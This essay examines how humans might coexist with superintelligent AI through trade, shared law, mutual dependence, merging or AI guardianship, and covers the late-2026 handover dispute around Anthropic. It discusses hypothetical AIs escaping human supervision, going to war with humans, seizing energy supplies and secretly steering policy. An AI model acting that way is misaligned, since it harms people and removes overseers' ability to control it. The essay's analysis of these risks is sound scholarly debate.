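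The model leaves out impatience. Salib and Goldstein say in a footnote that including it would generally just raise the number of trades required, but if the parties are impatient enough, no number of trades is enough. If each trade is worth a fraction *d* of the one before, an endless series of trades is worth 3/(1 − *d*), which exceeds 5,000 only if *d* is above 0.9994. At 0.999, the series is worth only 3,000. The same calculation applies if each trade has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being the last, perhaps because the machine finds another supplier. The figures are arbitrary, but trade clearly works best between parties who expect to want each other's goods for a very long time.

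War remains possible even when trade is worth more than 5,000. Trading is then the best response to a peaceful opponent, but attacking is still the best response to an attacker, so each side has to guess what the other will do. If lasting trade is worth *V* and the other side keeps the peace with probability *p*, trading is worth *pV* on average and attacking is worth 5,000*p* + 1,000(1 − *p*). Trading is better if *p* is above 1,000/(*V* − 4,000).

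| Value of lasting trade to each side | Confidence in the other side needed to choose trade |
|---|---|
| 5,001 | 99.9% |
| 6,000 | 50% |
| 14,000 | 10% |

When trade is barely worth more than war, each side has to be almost certain that the other will trade before it does so itself. Salib and Goldstein expect the gains from trade to become far larger than that, so less certainty would be needed. They also think the law could help AIs judge a government's intentions, because letting them own property is some evidence that the government means to trade.

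Some evidence from human societies links trade with peace. In Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims, there is less conflict between the two groups today. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace. Most studies of states also associate trade with peace, though Britain and Germany went to war in 1914 despite being major trading partners. This evidence concerns people, who have similar needs and abilities, so it only weakly supports the idea that trade would keep the peace between people and superintelligences.

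### How capable a machine can be before trade fails

Salib and Goldstein limit their argument to AIs of moderate power, which could hurt humanity but would run a real risk in trying. Humans can switch off weaker systems. The strongest ones could win a war with almost no losses and "may simply not need anything from humans". If people first consider rights for AIs when the machines are already that strong, they write, the decision makes no difference because humans are "dead either way".

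But a superintelligence doesn't automatically belong in the top group. Salib and Goldstein argue that a machine could be better than people at everything and still gain by hiring them. They compare such a machine to a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. An accountant would take an hour but charges $300. Doing the return herself would cost the lawyer $500 in lost fees, so she hires the accountant. Economists call this comparative advantage. In the same way, a machine whose only goal was to find prime numbers might pay people to maintain its servers, since using its own computing power for maintenance would leave less for finding primes.

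A machine short of computer chips has reason to hire people, because people don't need chips to live. If it is short of energy, human workers use up what it needs, and Salib and Goldstein accept that its best course would then be to seize the power supply and let people starve. They suggest that a very capable machine might end the shortage by building fusion reactors, which would make chips the bottleneck again and people worth hiring. But a machine with plenty of energy could use it to make more chips. According to *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026), the economics writer Noah Smith, whose argument Salib and Goldstein follow, makes an exception for this case. Mohseni's own model, which concerns what protects humans once they have no leverage, is less hopeful than either argument.

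Trade could also make a moderately powerful machine rich enough to become unstoppable. Salib and Goldstein propose legal duties to prevent this. AIs would be barred from improving themselves without human oversight and from buying weapons or political influence, and they would have to disclose how they used their computing power. Penalties would depend on how much a violation helped the machine escape control, even if the violation had not yet hurt anyone. They add that without rights there would be a war anyway, so at worst rights delay it. That follows only if the first game describes the situation correctly. If humans could have kept control of the machines for decades, giving them property would have created a danger needlessly.

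Their model also has a single AI player, which they think may be realistic because the first very capable AI might discourage investment in others, and its copies might all act together. With several independent machines, humans should be somewhat better off at first. Rival machines would bid against each other for human labour and land, and a machine that used its strength to attack humans would be weaker against the rest. But the machines could also buy from one another, and each new machine supplier would give them less reason to buy from people.

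### Shared law without shared values

The economist Robin Hanson argued in 2009 that people should worry less about giving machines the right values and more about sharing good laws with them. In Mohseni's summary, humans could live on retirement income from what they own. Hanson compared this to choosing a country to retire to. A pensioner abroad may have no skills that the locals want and may dislike their customs, but can still live comfortably if the locals respect other people's property.

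Hanson's proposal doesn't require people to be useful, so it might still work after human labour had lost its value. Its strength is that the machines would use the same law among themselves. If superintelligences relied on property rights to avoid fighting each other, a machine that seized human shares would undermine a rule that protected its own. A single dominant superintelligence wouldn't need that protection, so this is one of the few arguments that clearly work better with several superintelligences than with one.

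But a group can keep strict property law for its members and ignore it for everyone else. The American settlers who moved onto Haudenosaunee land used deeds, surveyors and courts to defend their claims against each other. Machines could easily draw a similar line around humans. A defender of Hanson could reply that such a line would frighten the older and weaker machines, which might expect to be excluded next. This seems plausible if machines quickly become obsolete and the obsolete ones still have some power. But their fear would do little to protect humans if the newest machines could outvote or overpower all the others. Hanson's scheme also needs someone to enforce the law, and humans would have to rely on the machines for that.

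### How bargaining could break down

If war is wasteful, the two sides should always be able to find a deal that both prefer to fighting. Salib and Goldstein give the example of a war over 100 units of resources that would destroy 20 of them. With an even chance of winning the remaining 80, each side expects 40 from fighting, so both would prefer any peaceful division that gives each more than 40. Two familiar problems can still prevent a deal, and Goldstein argues in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that both are especially likely between humans and AIs.

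One obstacle to a peaceful agreement is that each side may expect to win a war because nobody can measure AI strength reliably, a problem Rendall and colleagues raised about rival states. Goldstein adds that an AI's workings are hard to interpret, and that humans and AIs may draw different conclusions from the same information. If each side thinks it has a 70% chance of winning, each expects 56 units from war. Together they demand 112 units out of 100, so no division satisfies both. Having several machines would create more opportunities for this mistake, since humanity and five superintelligences make 15 pairs, and any pair might misjudge its relative strength.

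The other difficulty is the commitment problem, in which a party that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise to keep today's terms later. Suppose humans have an even chance of winning a war now but expect only a 10% chance in ten years. By then the AIs would expect 72 units from war, so they would not accept a deal that left humans with more than 28, while humans can expect 40 by fighting today. Unless ten years of peace are worth the difference, humans have a reason to attack before the AIs get stronger, and the AIs have a reason to expect an attack. Goldstein lists sudden jumps in AI capability among the causes, since a jump could change the balance of power before anyone could renegotiate.

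Salib and Goldstein claim that trade avoids this trap because it creates new wealth. I think this is too optimistic.

Suppose trade doubles the total to 200 units. In ten years, humans could get as much as 128 units without pushing the AIs into war, or as little as 8, which is all they could expect from fighting. Trade makes a good deal possible but doesn't give humans the power to insist on it. Goldstein's paper is about AI with broadly human abilities. With a much stronger superintelligence, war might be less likely because nobody would doubt the result, but humans would have to accept whatever terms it offered.

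### Ants, dogs and horses

A common objection to any trade with superintelligence is that humans don't trade with ants. Grace (2023) thinks the comparison is mistaken, because ants could do plenty of work that people would pay for, but people can't hire them without a way to tell them what to do or promise them anything in return. Ants could clean pipes and the outside of tall buildings, chase away other insects, or carry glue into cracks. She estimates that a million ants eat about 2 kg of food a day, or around $3 worth of sugar, and that for about $5 a day they could keep the floor of a small cafeteria clean. People can't get this work by force either, since all they can do is kill the ants and take their crumbs.

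AIs can talk to people, so an inability to communicate would not prevent trade between them. Even the simplest deal, in which one party moves out of the way and the other doesn't kill it, requires communication but very little skill. Grace concedes that humans may eventually be less useful to AIs than talking ants would be to humans, but she doubts that this has to happen at the same time as AIs become very powerful.

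Her argument deals with the ants, but dogs and horses are a harder case. People communicate with them well enough to direct their work, some of which is valuable, yet people don't trade with them. Owners feed them, train them and decide whether they breed. A party with that much control over another can get the benefits of trade without bargaining. A superintelligence might likewise find it easier to manage people than to pay them. Unlike dogs, humans can understand a contract and complain when someone breaks it, but that helps only if the machine has some reason to listen.

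### Legal personhood and human responsibility

Pope Leo XIV told AI scientists on October 30, 2026, that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility. Catholic World News reported the speech in *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*.

Companies have already tried to shift blame in this way. Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer, Jake Moffatt, wrong advice about claiming a discount after a death in his family. When he took the airline to a tribunal in British Columbia, the airline suggested, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this in 2024 and made Air Canada pay. If the chatbot had been a legal person with its own bank account, the airline would have had a better argument. Moffatt might then have won only against the chatbot, and he would have collected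 nothing if its account was empty.

Salib and Goldstein are concerned with AIs that have already escaped effective human supervision. Blaming the owner won't stop such an AI, but the threat of losing its own property might. A law could reconcile the two positions by letting an AI own things while still holding its maker liable for the damage it does, or by requiring the AI to carry insurance before it signs any contract. The Pope's warning seems strongest while humans still control the machines, because personhood would then give owners an excuse, and it becomes weaker as humans lose that control.

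Current law is consistent with the Pope's position. AI systems have no legal rights or duties of their own, as Salib and Goldstein observe, and an AI's contract would be unenforceable at best. Idaho (2022), North Dakota (2023) and Utah (2024) passed statutes that exclude AI from legal personhood. Courts in the United States and Britain have refused to recognise an AI as the inventor on a patent, in cases brought by the computer scientist Stephen Thaler. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested that the most sophisticated robots might one day become "electronic persons", but the EU did not make this law.

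An AI may be able to get around these rules by controlling a company. The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that a person could set up an American limited liability company, write an agreement that puts an AI in charge of it, and then withdraw, leaving the company with no members. The AI would not be a legal person, but it could own property and sign contracts through the company, which is one. Other lawyers doubt that courts would accept this. If they did, AIs could acquire much of what Salib and Goldstein propose without any of the accompanying duties.

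### An ecosystem of mutual need

The second form of partnership, Hiroshi Yamakawa's ecosystem scenario, relies less on courts. In this scenario, people, companies and AIs all need one another. Its supporters hope this network would be as robust as a natural ecosystem.

Inoue describes several ways the network could fail. Members might take quick profits that harm the network, or exhaust a shared resource. One faulty AI could also pass its errors to the others until the whole system broke down. These coordination failures could happen even if every member needed the others. A separate and more basic risk is that machines would need one another but not people.

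Yamakawa followed the scenario with an *Intelligence Symbiosis Manifesto* in 2025. Inoue cites it but concedes that how to reach such a world in practice is still an urgent question. In 2024 Yamakawa had already proposed "post-singularity symbiosis", a field of research into how people could live alongside superintelligence, on the assumption that it may have overwhelming influence. That assumption is less comfortable than a network of equals. Biologists use "symbiosis" for any close, lasting association between species, including parasitism, and call it mutualism only when both sides benefit.

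*A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human-AI Coexistence* models mutual dependence between humans and AIs mathematically, on physical, psychological and social layers. In the model, each side benefits from what the other supplies, conflict weakens the relationship, and governance stabilises it. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, the system has exactly one equilibrium and settles into it from any starting point. In its simulations, well-governed mutualism scores highly on an index of coexistence, with almost no domination. Too little or too much governance may let one side dominate, trap both in a relationship that benefits them little, or stifle development.

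The simulations test the equations and contain no observations of people living with advanced AI. They are useful mainly for showing that mutual benefit alone isn't enough in the model, since ungoverned links between the two sides can increase fragility and domination. Including a stabilising governor in the model also leaves out much of the difficulty, because in practice the governor would be a human institution, an AI or a mixture of the two, and would have to correct a superintelligence that might resist.

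Dependence can also become one-sided, with humans needing AI more than it needs them. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, describe hospitals where AI routinely reads scans. Junior radiologists learn to see what the AI sees, senior ones lose skills they no longer practise, and the AI learns from doctors who mostly confirm its answers. After some years the doctors can't do without the AI, but the AI has learned little new from them. Trivedi and colleagues want developers to make interdependence a basic design principle and to preserve human agency deliberately. Their example suggests that ordinary use won't achieve either by itself.

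Designers could try to make machines depend on people, for example by using chips that need human permission to run, like those in Buterin's soft pause. Unlike electricity, which a machine needs anyway, permission only removes an obstacle that people put there, so the machine would have every reason to look for a way around it.

### Merging with machines

Some people would avoid the problem by merging humans with AI. Buterin prefers this option, and Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, had earlier called it probably the best case in his 2017 essay *The Merge*. Altman reasoned that two species will come into conflict if both want to be dominant. If people become part of the superintelligence, they don't have to bargain with it or hope that it will keep its promises.

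Brain-computer interfaces are at an early stage. Neuralink put its first implant into a human patient in January 2024, and he was soon able to move a cursor by thought. The brain's own speed may be a more lasting limit than the implant's. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister of Caltech estimate that human thought and behaviour run at roughly 10 bits per second, however much information the senses take in. A faster connection to a computer might therefore not help a person decide faster.

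In a multipolar world, a person merged with a machine would lose to faster machines if the human part had to approve each decision. The person could let the machine part decide more and more by itself, but eventually the human part would no longer be in control. Merged people might also find it hard to tell which of their wishes were their own, so the problem of alignment would still exist within a single mind. Software copies of human brains could perhaps run fast enough to compete, but nobody can make one, and philosophers disagree about whether a copy would be the same person.

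Merging would also leave out anyone who refused the implant or couldn't afford it. These people would face merged humans as well as machines, and would have about as little to offer one as the other.

### What biology suggests about unequal partners

Relationships between very unequal species can last. Salib and Goldstein mention the cleaner fish that swim into the mouths of predators and eat the debris from their teeth. The predator could swallow the cleaner but does better to let it work. Similarly, soybean plants supply sugar to bacteria in their roots, and the bacteria supply nitrogen in return. When researchers prevented some of the bacteria from supplying nitrogen, the plants appeared to cut off those bacteria's oxygen, and the bacteria reproduced only about half as much. In both cases the weaker partner provides something that the stronger one can't easily get elsewhere.

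Mohseni notes that such leverage keeps partners from exploiting each other, and that mutualisms often break down when one side stops needing the other. He adds that the best-known lasting relationships between very unequal partners are unbalanced. Mitochondria, which supply most of the energy in human cells, descend from free-living bacteria that moved into another cell well over a billion years ago. Most of their genes later moved to that cell's nucleus. Human mitochondria now have only 37 genes, while the nucleus holds the genes for more than a thousand of the proteins they use. Mitochondria have survived extremely well, but the host cell controls them. In a similar union with superintelligence, humans could be the controlled partner.

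Even this kind of security lasts only while the host needs the work done. *Monocercomonoides*, a single-celled organism from the gut of a chinchilla, has no mitochondrion, though its ancestors had one. Anna Karnkowska and her colleagues, who reported the discovery in 2016, found that it gets energy by breaking down nutrients in the main body of the cell. Mitochondria usually do one other essential job, helping to assemble the iron-sulphur clusters that many proteins need. *Monocercomonoides* acquired genes from bacteria that do this job instead, and could then lose the mitochondrion without dying.

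Nearly all eukaryotes have kept their mitochondria, or at least a remnant of them. *Monocercomonoides* was the first that biologists found without any trace of a mitochondrion. But it acquired the right genes through a rare accident, whereas a superintelligence that found its human suppliers slow or unreliable could set out to replace them.

Horses lost their position much faster. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules in 1915 and about 3 million in 1960, because tractors, trucks and cars took over their work and farmers stopped breeding them. Horses could still pull ploughs as well as before, and presumably still had a comparative advantage in something, but comparative advantage doesn't guarantee that a worker will earn enough to cover the cost of its food. Around 1915, roughly a quarter of American cropland grew feed for horses and mules, and once machines could do the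 work, farmers had better uses for the land. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge the same difficulty with energy.

Humans start from a much better position than horses did, because they own almost everything, write the laws and can see the change coming. Horses had no property to live on when tractors replaced them. The fall in horse numbers is therefore strong evidence against relying on useful labour alone, but much weaker evidence against Hanson's retirement plan, which relies on property. Several million horses live in the United States today, most of them because people enjoy riding them or like having them around.

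## Tutelage: humans under the care of several AI guardians

Tutelage, the last of the three models, relies on guardians that want the people in their care to do well, whereas a ruler might spare its subjects because it profits from them. Elon Musk expects people to depend largely on the goodwill of superintelligence, "like pet Labradors", according to an Axios report quoted in *Being Against Handoverism* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

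Few people find tutelage attractive at first, but it became one of the most disputed ideas in AI in late 2026 because some of the people who build AI systems regard it as the best outcome available.

### The case for handover

A handover is a deliberate transfer of governing power to AI. Its supporters expect people to survive and live well, but no longer to govern. Scott Alexander's essay *Against Against Handover* (October 2026) argues for taking the idea seriously. He distinguishes it from the wish that AI should replace humanity, which some people do hold. Ruxandra Teslo's *Handing over humanity* (2026) quotes an essay by Ginevra Lily Davis that describes humans as "an intermediary step" on the way to machines.

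Alexander treats government as a service that machines might take over, as they have taken over others. Lifts once had human operators, and hardly anyone now feels less free for riding without one. If we judge a government by whether it keeps people safe, settles disputes fairly and looks after the sick, then we should welcome a machine that does all this better. A defender of this view can add that one vote almost never changes an election, so most people would give up very little power.

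Supporters also argue that an obedient superintelligence would give its owners more power than any dictator has had. Joint ownership by many states might prevent that, but so might a guardian that cares about everyone and takes no orders. An employee of a large AI laboratory told Teslo that rule by a benevolent AI was not his preferred outcome, but that he saw no other option once superintelligence existed and thought it much better than everyone dying.

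Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, dislikes handover but thinks every other plan he knows of is at least as bad, except not building superintelligence. He thinks most AI companies talk about democracy because they have no plan either. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI, has proposed that humans stay in charge by using AI to monitor AI, with aligned systems keeping ahead of misaligned ones. Mowshowitz objects that this would require limiting the speed of progress, and that Barak doesn't know a good way to do so.

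The argument from alternatives depends on the assumption that nobody can stop superintelligence from arriving. If governments can delay it, the same argument favours delay. The comparison with services holds only if people can cancel the handover. Someone who distrusts lifts can take the stairs, and a building's owner can change the lift company, but a government can use force against people who never wanted its services.

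### Five degrees of guardianship

The debate includes five visions of AI government that differ in how much the machines would control: Kemalist AI, President Claude, Parliament of Angels, Night Watchman and God. The first four names borrow from political ideas that help explain them.

Kemalism is named after Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, the founder of modern Turkey. After his death, the Turkish army regarded itself as the guardian of his secular republic. It usually let civilians govern, but it overthrew them in 1960 and 1980, allowing elections within about three years each time. An AI that followed this pattern would leave politics to humans until they threatened something fundamental. The name "President Claude", after Anthropic's AI, suggests a machine in an office that a human now holds. A parliament of angels would be an assembly of benevolent machines. "Night watchman" is a nineteenth-century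 term for a state that protects people from violence and theft and does little else.

God has no such limits. Alexander writes that if people built a godlike AI and satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned, they could just tell it to "please arrange the world as you see fit". Teslo, who quotes the passage, thinks he favours this version.

| Vision, read in this way | What machines would decide | Number of machines |
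|---|---|---|
| Kemalist AI | When human politicians have gone too far | One, or several acting together |
| President Claude | Daily government, under a constitution | One for each country that chooses it |
| Parliament of Angels | Laws and policies | Several by definition |
| Night Watchman | When to use force against a threat | One, or several with separate territories |
| God | Anything it chooses | One |

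A guardian that rarely acts can still rule. The Turkish army governed directly for only a few years, but every elected prime minister had to consider what it would tolerate. A night watchman that alone decides what counts as a threat would have similar power. If voters could remove it in practice, President Claude could leave more to humans than either, and would be closer to management than to tutelage.

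Only the parliament requires several machines, and its advantage is easiest to see when applying Alexander's condition that people first satisfy themselves that the machines are aligned. Suppose nine in ten candidate machines are misaligned, and a test passes every aligned machine but catches 99% of the others. Out of 1,000 candidates, 100 aligned machines and 9 misaligned ones pass. A machine that passes therefore has about one chance in 12 of being misaligned, which is a high risk to take with an all-powerful ruler. If five such machines govern by majority vote and their flaws are independent, the chance that three or more are misaligned is about one in 200. But if all five share a design, so that a flaw the test misses in one is present in all of them, the chance is again about one in 12.

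### The Culture

Supporters of tutelage often point to the Culture, a civilisation in a series of novels by Iain M. Banks published between 1987 and 2012. Vastly intelligent machines called Minds run its starships and space habitats. Its human citizens need no money or jobs, live for centuries, and spend their time on games, art, love affairs and travel. Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, discussed one of the novels, *The Player of Games*, at the end of his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* and described the Culture's principles as similar to his own.

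The Culture has many guardians. Its people can move to another ship or habitat if they dislike the Mind in charge. In a 1994 essay about the setting, Banks described frequent referendums in which each citizen has one vote. Part of the Culture broke away peacefully because it refused to join a war. The Minds also discipline one another, mostly through reputation. In *Excession*, they shun a ship that reads people's thoughts without permission.

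Banks was less sure about this arrangement than some of his admirers are. The hero of the first Culture novel, *Consider Phlebas*, fights for the Culture's enemies because he doesn't want machines to run people's lives. In *Excession*, a group of Minds secretly steers the Culture towards war with a cruel neighbouring species, and human citizens could hardly have discovered the plot on their own.

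Banks's novels are useful for seeing what a supporter of tutelage wants, including much that handing power to AIs would not by itself provide, such as freedom to leave and many rulers of similar strength. They are not evidence that AI guardians would be kind, since the Minds are kind because Banks wrote them that way.

### Hinton's maternal machines

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, has suggested that researchers give AI something like maternal instincts so that it cares about people. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he argued that people would fail if they tried to dominate machines much cleverer than themselves. The only case he knew of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one was a baby controlling its mother. He expected caring machines to keep their maternal instincts because they wouldn't want people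 to die, but he admitted that he didn't know how to create such instincts technically. Fei-Fei Li, another prominent AI researcher, disagreed with him at the same conference and called for AI that preserves human dignity and agency.

Hinton's example shows that a weak party can influence a strong one without being able to hurt it. But a baby's control is narrow. Crying brings food and attention but doesn't affect where the family lives or whether it goes to war. Maternal care also has limits, even after millions of years of evolution. In 1974 the biologist Robert Trivers explained why we should expect mothers and their young to disagree. A mother shares only half her genes with each of her offspring, so evolution favours weaning a baby sooner than the baby would like, to save resources for others.

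Babies also grow up, and good mothers prepare them to leave. Nothing comparable would happen to humans whose guardians kept getting cleverer.

Having several AI mothers creates a further difficulty, because mothers favour their own children. A bear defending her cubs is dangerous to everyone else. If each machine felt motherly only towards its own users, war between machines could become more likely, with each side sincerely protecting its children. Designers would have to make the instinct apply to all humans, which is less natural and perhaps harder to build.

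### Dahl on rule by the wise

The political scientist Robert Dahl examined the general idea, which he called guardianship, in *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989). It holds that ordinary people are not competent to govern themselves and should leave government to a minority with better knowledge and character. Plato gave the idea its classic form, and Dahl considered it democracy's most serious rival.

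Dahl accepts that sensible people rely on experts. But a patient chooses the surgeon and can refuse the operation, while people under a guardian give up the final decision about almost everything. To deserve that power, guardians would need to know what is good for people, know how to bring it about, and reliably want to do so. Dahl doubts that any group could meet these requirements. He points out that rulers who claimed to look after groups without political power have usually neglected those groups' interests, as happened to Black southerners in the United States after they lost the vote.

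Superintelligence would weaken part of this argument. A machine could easily know more than any ministry about how to reach a given goal, and it might predict what each person would want after careful thought. It would also lack a human ruler's motive to enrich relatives. Dahl's history is about human rulers, and a defender of handover can fairly say that we can't infer from it how a well-designed machine would behave.

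His point about goals holds up better. Suppose a city can build one of two flood barriers. With the first, 100 people will certainly drown over the next century. The second has a 99% chance that nobody drowns and a 1% chance that 9,000 do. It has fewer expected deaths, 90 against 100, but it risks destroying the city. A more intelligent guardian could estimate these odds better, but that wouldn't settle whether to take the risk. A guardian could ask every resident, but it would still have to decide how much weight to give cautious and bold residents, so two perfectly benevolent guardians might choose different barriers.

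Dahl also presumes that adults are the best judges of their own interests unless compelling evidence shows otherwise. Supporters of handover expect to have such evidence one day, but the people assessing it would be the same people whose judgement is supposedly too poor for self-government. Supporters can reply that recognising a good doctor is much easier than being one. That is true, but patients recognise good doctors partly by trying them and leaving the bad ones, so the reply works only if people can reverse the handover.

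### Mill's objection to a good despot

John Stuart Mill's objection applies even to guardians who are never wrong. In *On Liberty* (1859), he argued that society may use force against an adult only to prevent harm to others, not merely for that person's own good. He thought people develop judgement by making choices, much as they develop muscles by using them. In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), he imagined an excellent despot, a man "of superhuman mental activity" who manages all the affairs of a passive people. He expected the people to lose interest in public questions, because their opinions would make no difference.

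A guardian might answer that most people already have little influence on public affairs and exercise their judgement at work, at home and among friends. A night-watchman guardian would leave these parts of life alone, and could even give people more freedom in them by ending poverty, which restricts choices more than many laws do. This answer is good for limited guardians but much less convincing for a godlike one, whose better judgement could extend to every career and marriage.

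In *Rule by AI*, Koenfucius (2026) mentions a poll in which a large majority turned down a blissful life as well-kept pets, and concludes that an AI ruler's mission can't simply be to maximise happiness.

A guardian could try to use the exception Mill made to his principle for children and for peoples he called "barbarians", for whom he thought despotism legitimate if it aimed at their improvement. Mill worked for the East India Company for 35 years, and the exception covered its rule over India. A superintelligence might see all humans much as Mill saw Indians. The precedent should worry people, because a thoughtful defender of liberty misjudged millions of capable adults. But even on Mill's terms, the exception justifies only a despotism that prepares its subjects to do without it.

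John Stuart Mill argued that people should not be free to sell themselves into slavery, because the sale would end the freedom that was the reason for respecting their choices. A permanent handover of power to AI guardians seems open to the same objection, even if every living person voted for it, and it would also bind their children, who had no vote.

### Amodei and the dispute over Anthropic

The argument reached the newspapers on November 25, 2026. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report, described a common view inside Anthropic that humanity should give up some decision-making power to superintelligent systems. *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) recounts that Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI had warned against a "handover" of society or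 a loss of control.

Amodei answered the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will. In his post, quoted in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026), he wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". He would not hand governing over to AI, but he thinks it clearly desirable in many cases to give AI more independence in particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, according to *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (Ya Libnan, 2026). Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) that he also accused his rivals of "vibes-based" positioning.

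Observers disagree about whether to believe Amodei's denial. Mowshowitz finds it consistent with Amodei's earlier public statements, and the nearest he found to a counterexample was a slide from a 2023 company presentation. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks Amodei's writing and more explicit remarks by other Anthropic leaders make it reasonable to infer that he supports handover. The Straits Times notes that Amodei's reply didn't address his previous remarks on the subject.

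Both sides can cite *Machines of Loving Grace*. Among several possible future economies, it mentions one in which AI systems distribute resources to people according to what the systems think worth rewarding. That would be tutelage, at least in economic matters. But Amodei offered it as speculation about a distant problem, not as a plan. The record seems to support his denial as a statement of what he wants, but it offers less evidence about what his company's work will lead to.

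What the wider profession thinks is even less certain. Williams cites Teslo's personal estimate, which doesn't come from a survey, that 30 to 40 percent of the AI safety community supports handover, with more support inside the companies. Teslo had moved to San Francisco three weeks before she wrote the essay, so her estimate may mostly reflect the people she happened to meet. Some well-known researchers openly reject handover, including Jan Leike, who disputes that the field has a "silent consensus" in its favour.

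Amodei's distinction between tasks and government is also hard to keep in practice. Drafting a budget is a task, but if legislators approve whatever budget an AI drafts, the AI has in effect taken over part of the government without anyone deciding that it should.

### What the public wants

Polls find that large majorities of Americans oppose handing control to AI. In October 2026, an AP-NORC poll found that eight in ten wanted AI kept under human control and 64% thought it was developing too fast (Fortune, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*, 2026).

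*Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) reports a Blue Rose Research survey that asked more directly about the futures AI developers describe as success. The firm questioned just over 2,000 people, selected to represent American adults.

| Blue Rose Research question | Share |
|---|---|
| Want humans to make all major decisions | 68% |
| See an AI-run future negatively | 67% |
| Oppose a world without work | 65% |
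| Reject living in a world run by superintelligent AI | 59% |
| Would press a button to stop AI from advancing | 58% |

The opposition is broad but not quite uniform. If the same people answered both questions, at least 9% wanted humans to make all major decisions but did not reject a world run by superintelligent AI. Some of them were probably unsure, since 15% had no settled opinion even on a world without work, which most people can picture.

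Respondents were judging a short description of something nobody has experienced. They might feel differently about a night watchman with a ten-year term than about an all-powerful ruler, and neither poll shows what people in China, India or Nigeria would accept. Opinions might also change after a handover if people saw it working well, as passengers got used to lifts without operators. But people would need to be able to reverse the handover if they changed their minds, and without that option their contentment wouldn't show that they consent.

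Teslo's question about where most people's consent would come in therefore has no good answer yet. Alexander's condition for his godlike ruler is that "we" determine its alignment to our own satisfaction, but in practice "we" could be a few hundred employees of one company.

### A tutelage that was meant to end

Humans have already tried tutelage over other humans under international law. After the Second World War, seven states administered eleven territories under United Nations trusteeship. Most of the territories were former colonies of the powers defeated in the two world wars. The UN Charter obliged the trustees to promote progress towards self-government or independence, and a Trusteeship Council examined their reports, sent visiting missions and received petitions from the inhabitants. The last trusteeship, in Palau, ended in 1994. In Somalia, the UN limited Italy's trusteeship in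 advance to ten years from 1950, and the country became independent in 1960.

The trustees sometimes harmed the people in their care. The United States tested nuclear weapons in the Marshall Islands while holding them in trust. In 1954, after fallout from one test burned islanders, Marshallese leaders petitioned the UN to stop the explosions. The Council urged the Americans to take more precautions, and the tests went on until 1958. On Nauru, phosphate mining under Australian management stripped much of the island. Nauru became independent in 1968, later sued Australia at the International Court of Justice, and received a settlement of 107 million Australian dollars in 1993.

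AI tutelage would differ from UN trusteeship in ways that mostly make it harder to end. The claim that Samoans or Tanganyikans were not ready to govern themselves reflected colonial habits more than their abilities, and they could take over as soon as the trustees left. The gap between humans and superintelligences would be real and would probably keep growing, so humans might never be ready. The trustees were also finding it expensive to stay, and they faced demands to end colonial rule from the newly independent countries that joined the UN every few years. Humans under AI guardians would have no such outside allies, unless other machines took that role.

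### Leaving one guardian for another

People with several guardians to choose from could leave one for another, as citizens of the Culture change ships, while an unhappy ward of a single guardian has nowhere to go. Leaving has a great advantage over the oversight that management requires, because a person doesn't have to understand a guardian's policies to know that life under it is miserable. If guardians want wards, the risk of losing them is a reason to treat them well.

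However, people can leave a guardian only if it lets them go and someone else is willing to take them in. About three million people left East Germany before its government closed the border in Berlin in 1961. A guardian that closed its border because it sincerely believed life elsewhere would harm its people could be harder to argue with than one that only wanted to keep people who were useful to it.

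Competition for wards could also make the care worse. If guardians gained influence with each new ward, they might offer whatever was most tempting, much as separated parents sometimes try to win over a child with sweets and late bedtimes. Some people would still choose well, but others would end up with the guardian that was best at persuasion.

People who can choose between guardians may still be unable to refuse them all. In 1961 the UN held a vote in the British Cameroons, a trust territory in West Africa. The inhabitants could join Nigeria or the Republic of Cameroon, but the ballot did not offer separate independence. The north chose Nigeria and the south chose Cameroon. Several superintelligences could similarly let humanity vote on which of them should be its guardian, and count the votes honestly, without offering independence from them all.

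### Peoples divided between guardians

Britain and France had also split the former German colony of Togoland between them, and the border ran through the lands of the Ewe people. From 1947 the Ewe petitioned the Trusteeship Council for reunification, and Sylvanus Olympio, who later became Togo's first president, put their case in person. In 1956 British Togoland voted to join the territory that became Ghana, although majorities in its southern districts, where many Ewe lived, voted against. The Ewe were not reunified and still live on both sides of the border.

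AI guardians could divide people without drawing a border. Suppose one guardian puts more weight on personal liberty and another on religious tradition. People would choose between them, and each guardian would then educate the children of those who chose it. After fifty years the two populations might understand each other much less well, and each would rely on its own guardian for news about the other. That could be good, since people who disagree about how to live would no longer have to share a government. It could also produce blocs that see every quarrel between their guardians as their own.

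How much people benefit from having several guardians depends on whom the guardians care about. Machines that cared equally about all humans would have little reason to compete for territory or to keep anyone from moving, and it would hardly matter which one a person lived under, but machines that cared only about their own wards might sacrifice those of other guardians. Having several guardians therefore helps most in an intermediate case, where some are bad enough that people need to leave and others are good enough to take those people in.

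### Withdrawing consent

A handover could have a fixed term, after which people would vote on whether to renew it. The Roman Republic appointed dictators in emergencies for up to six months, and for about three centuries the dictators gave up the office. Sulla revived the office in 82 BC without a time limit, though he later resigned. In 44 BC Caesar became dictator for life. The time limit worked only while dictators respected it or feared other powerful Romans.

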